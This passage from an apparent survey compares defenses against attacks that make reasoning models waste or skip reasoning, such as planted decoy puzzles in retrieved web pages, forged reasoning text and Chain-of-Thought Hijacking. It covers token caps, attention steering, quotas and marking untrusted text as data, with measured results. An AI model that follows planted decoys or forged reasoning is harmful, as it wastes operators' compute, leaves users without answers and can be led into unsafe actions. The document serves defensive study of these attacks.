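Stopping the model always leaves the user without an answer, so some researchers have tried to steer it back to normal reasoning. *When Reasoning Goes Astray* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents RADAR, which tracks how a model divides its attention between the prompt and its own output. A classifier uses these measurements to predict whether the chain will end in a loop or excessive reflection. If so, RADAR shifts the model's attention toward the pattern seen in normal reasoning and lets it continue. RADAR needs access to the model's internal values, so only a provider or someone running an open-weight model can use it.

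Across five open-weight models, RADAR lowered the share of attacked responses that ended in a loop from 37.0% to 27.2%. Average accuracy on ordinary questions rose from 67.5% to 71.5%, though the gain may be due to chance. A cruder method, which bans the model from repeating any sequence of three tokens, eliminated loops on the one model tested, but it reduced accuracy on ordinary questions from 66.4% to 58.4% because correct answers often repeat phrases. Ending loops doesn't necessarily end long reasoning, since a model can continue with different words.

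Raising RADAR's confidence threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased its average detection accuracy from 75.4% to 88.4% but delayed the alarm. For one attack, the alarm came after an average of 997 tokens at a threshold of 0.5 and 2,461 at 0.9, which was later than the average start of the loop at 2,141. The researchers tested RADAR on questions with missing information and on prompts designed to cause loops or excessive reflection, but not on OverThink's puzzles.

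### Token caps

A hard cap on reasoning tokens limits how many an attack can waste, even if nobody detects it. Suppose a question normally takes 750 reasoning tokens, close to o1's average on the factual questions in the OverThink tests, and a decoy raises this to 7,300. The slowdown factor is 9.7 without a cap, but a cap of 4,000 tokens limits it to 4,000 / 750, or about 5.3.

But a cap may leave the user with no answer. If the model starts with the puzzle, it reaches the cap before it has answered the question. If the software tries again and the same thing happens, the two attempts use 8,000 tokens, which costs the operator more than the uncapped attack would have.

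This happened often in Aziz and Kibria's tests of small models. Under OverThink, 98% of responses from their main model and 100% of those from Qwen3-8B contained no usable answer. Qwen3-8B's attacked responses averaged 8,192 tokens, which was apparently the limit. Its slowdown factor of 24.3 is therefore the limit divided by its normal length of 337 tokens, and might have been higher with a higher limit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered all 30 attacked questions, although its responses were 21.3 times as long as normal.

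Reserving some tokens for the answer avoids an empty reply. With a total cap of 4,000 tokens and 500 reserved, the software ends the chain of thought after 3,500 tokens and has the model answer. The reasoning slowdown factor is then at most 4.7. But if the puzzle uses up all 3,500 tokens, the model answers the real question without having reasoned about it. This may be enough for an easy question but not for competition mathematics, where Qwen3.5-9B did much worse with thinking off. The unfinished puzzle in the context might make the answer even worse.

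An operator can use budget forcing to reserve tokens this way on an open-weight model. This is more difficult on commercial models, where the hard token limit usually covers both the reasoning and the answer.

Caps also cut off legitimate work. The models in the ReasoningBomb tests averaged about three times the 4,000-token cap on competition mathematics problems. In the RADAR tests, which used less difficult questions, Qwen3.6-27B averaged 1,246 tokens on simple mathematics and geography questions and 2,702 on harder questions about science, history and economics. Some responses to the harder group would probably still exceed a 4,000-token cap, which is only about 1.5 times that group's average.

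A separate cap for each kind of task reduces this problem. A service could set a cap of 2,000 reasoning tokens for factual questions answered from retrieved pages and a much higher cap for mathematics. The lower cap would limit the slowdown factor in the example to 2.7. The operator should choose the cap without using the retrieved page, as Kumar and colleagues propose for estimates of reasoning length.

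### Minimum reasoning

Requiring a minimum amount of reasoning protects against attacks that make a model think less. On an open-weight model, budget forcing can enforce a minimum as well as a maximum. On a commercial model, an operator can flag requests with unusually short reasoning, as OpenAI's researchers suggested for the think-less attack, and rerun them.

No one seems to have published a test of a token minimum against that attack. In the budget experiments, QwQ-32B ignored planted instructions about twice as often at the largest budget as at the smallest, so if an attack cut its reasoning short, restoring the full length might recover much of that difference.

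The drawback is that the model also has to reason about questions that don't need it. Qwen3.5-9B, for example, would no longer save computation on MATH500 by skipping its reasoning on easy problems.

A minimum length doesn't ensure that the model reasons about the right thing, such as the peanuts rather than the calories in the recipe example. In the annotated chains from *Beyond Content Safety*, when a prompt contained a planted wrong answer, almost half of the errors (48.7%) were calculation errors, where the model wrote out its reasoning but got it wrong. About a third (33.5%) were conclusions reached without supporting reasoning, and a minimum might prevent some of these. A minimum wouldn't help against forged reasoning that keeps the chain at its usual length.

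### Quotas for each account

A quota limits the total cost of an account's requests, including valid puzzles that contain nothing for a content monitor to block. Suppose a flat-rate service gives each account 400,000 tokens a day, and a million tokens cost the provider $2. The provider then spends at most $24 per account in a 30-day month. The quota allows about 148 ordinary questions a day at 2,700 tokens each, but only five of SMTrap's zebra puzzles, which averaged 76,362 tokens.

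Token limits also restrict legitimate users with hard questions. A student working on competition problems could submit only about 33 a day. The provider could sell larger allowances, but an attacker can also open more accounts.

Quotas are a poor defense against decoys in web pages because the attack uses up the victim's own allowance. The 400,000-token quota would cover the reasoning for about 530 normal questions at 750 tokens each, but only 54 if every question retrieved a page with the decoy. An operator could look for the cause by grouping requests by retrieved page instead of by account. If reasoning is ten times as long whenever a certain page appears, that page is worth inspecting.

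Zhang and colleagues' survey of resource attacks also describes systems that schedule or queue requests so that a few long responses don't delay everyone else. They can keep a service available under attack, but by themselves they don't reduce the number of tokens an attacked request uses.

### Separating untrusted text from instructions

Input controls can prevent wasted reasoning altogether if they detect the attack. Llama Guard, a filter for harmful content, missed all 50 OverThink prompts in Aziz and Kibria's tests and the decoys in the original OverThink study. In one test, detectors for long-reasoning prompts caught few ReasoningBomb puzzles. Filtering or paraphrasing a page can also remove facts the user needs.

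Another approach is to mark retrieved text as data and tell the model not to follow instructions inside it. This helps against a decoy that tells the model to solve the puzzle first. It helps less against a tailored decoy, because the model can start solving the puzzle without being told to.

Marking the text also doesn't guarantee the model will keep it separate from its own reasoning. Illendula and colleagues found that removing reasoning markers from planted text could move a leak from the model's answer into its chain of thought instead of preventing it. They recommend detecting text that imitates a model's reasoning style, not just its markers. They also warn that a defense that works on one model may fail on another, so operators should test the model they use with forged text in its style.

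For agents, they recommend limiting what the agent can do and alerting the user to unusual actions, such as opening a network connection while summarizing a document. These controls can prevent harm even if the agent has accepted the forged reasoning, though the researchers didn't measure how well the controls work.

### Training models to give up

A model that recognized an unsolvable problem could say so instead of trying one method after another. *Inducing Overthink*, which used a genetic algorithm to mix up the parts of math problems, suggests training models on incomplete and contradictory questions so that they learn to decline or ask for clarification. Wang and colleagues suspect that current training rewards long answers and repeated self-checking when a model is uncertain. They didn't train a model on such questions, so the benefit is unknown.

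In the RADAR tests, questions with missing information sent the five models into loops 60.8% of the time, more often than either optimized attack in the same comparison. RADAR reduced the rate only to 52.8%. Training might work better because it could teach the model that asking for the missing fact is an acceptable answer.

It would not help with a valid Sudoku, which has a solution but takes a long time to solve. For planted puzzles, the model would need to learn to ignore work irrelevant to the user's question. Researchers have trained models to use fewer tokens, but Zhang and colleagues' survey found that most methods for reducing overthinking aim at efficiency on ordinary requests, not at resisting attackers. A useful test would measure both how many tokens the trained model saves under attack and how often it abandons hard but solvable problems.

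### What each control protects

The table compares the controls by what they observe and their likely effect on each kind of harm. The entries for minimum reasoning and quotas are inferred from how those controls work, since nobody seems to have tested them against these attacks.

| Control | What it observes | Cost | Answer | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful-content filter | Input | Misses decoys | No protection from decoys | Can block openly harmful requests |
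| Marking untrusted text | Input | Helps if the decoy relies on an instruction | Same | Helps, but forged reasoning may get through |
| Token cap | Chain length | Limited for each request | May be lost | May cut off safety reasoning |
| Cap with reserved tokens | Chain length | Limited for each request | Given, but perhaps hasty | May cut off safety reasoning |
| Minimum reasoning | Chain length | Higher | Helps against skipped reasoning | Helps against skipped reasoning |
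| RecurGuard | Chain content | About 92% saved on detected decoys | Lost when it stops the model | Not tested |
| Second model checking steps | Chain content | Lower under attack, but the monitor adds its own | Fewer wrong answers, more missing ones | Not tested on jailbreaks |
| Token quota | Account use | Limited for each account | No protection | No protection |

Most of the measurements concern compute use. RecurGuard wasn't tested on jailbreaks, and it would probably miss Chain-of-Thought Hijacking because that attack puts its puzzle in the user's question. A token limit wouldn't reliably stop the attack either. A step-by-step monitor might notice the harmful request, but the one Wang and colleagues built checks whether reasoning is logical and efficient, which harmful reasoning can also be. An operator would need a separate check for harmful content in the answer, and in the reasoning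 too if users or tools can see it.
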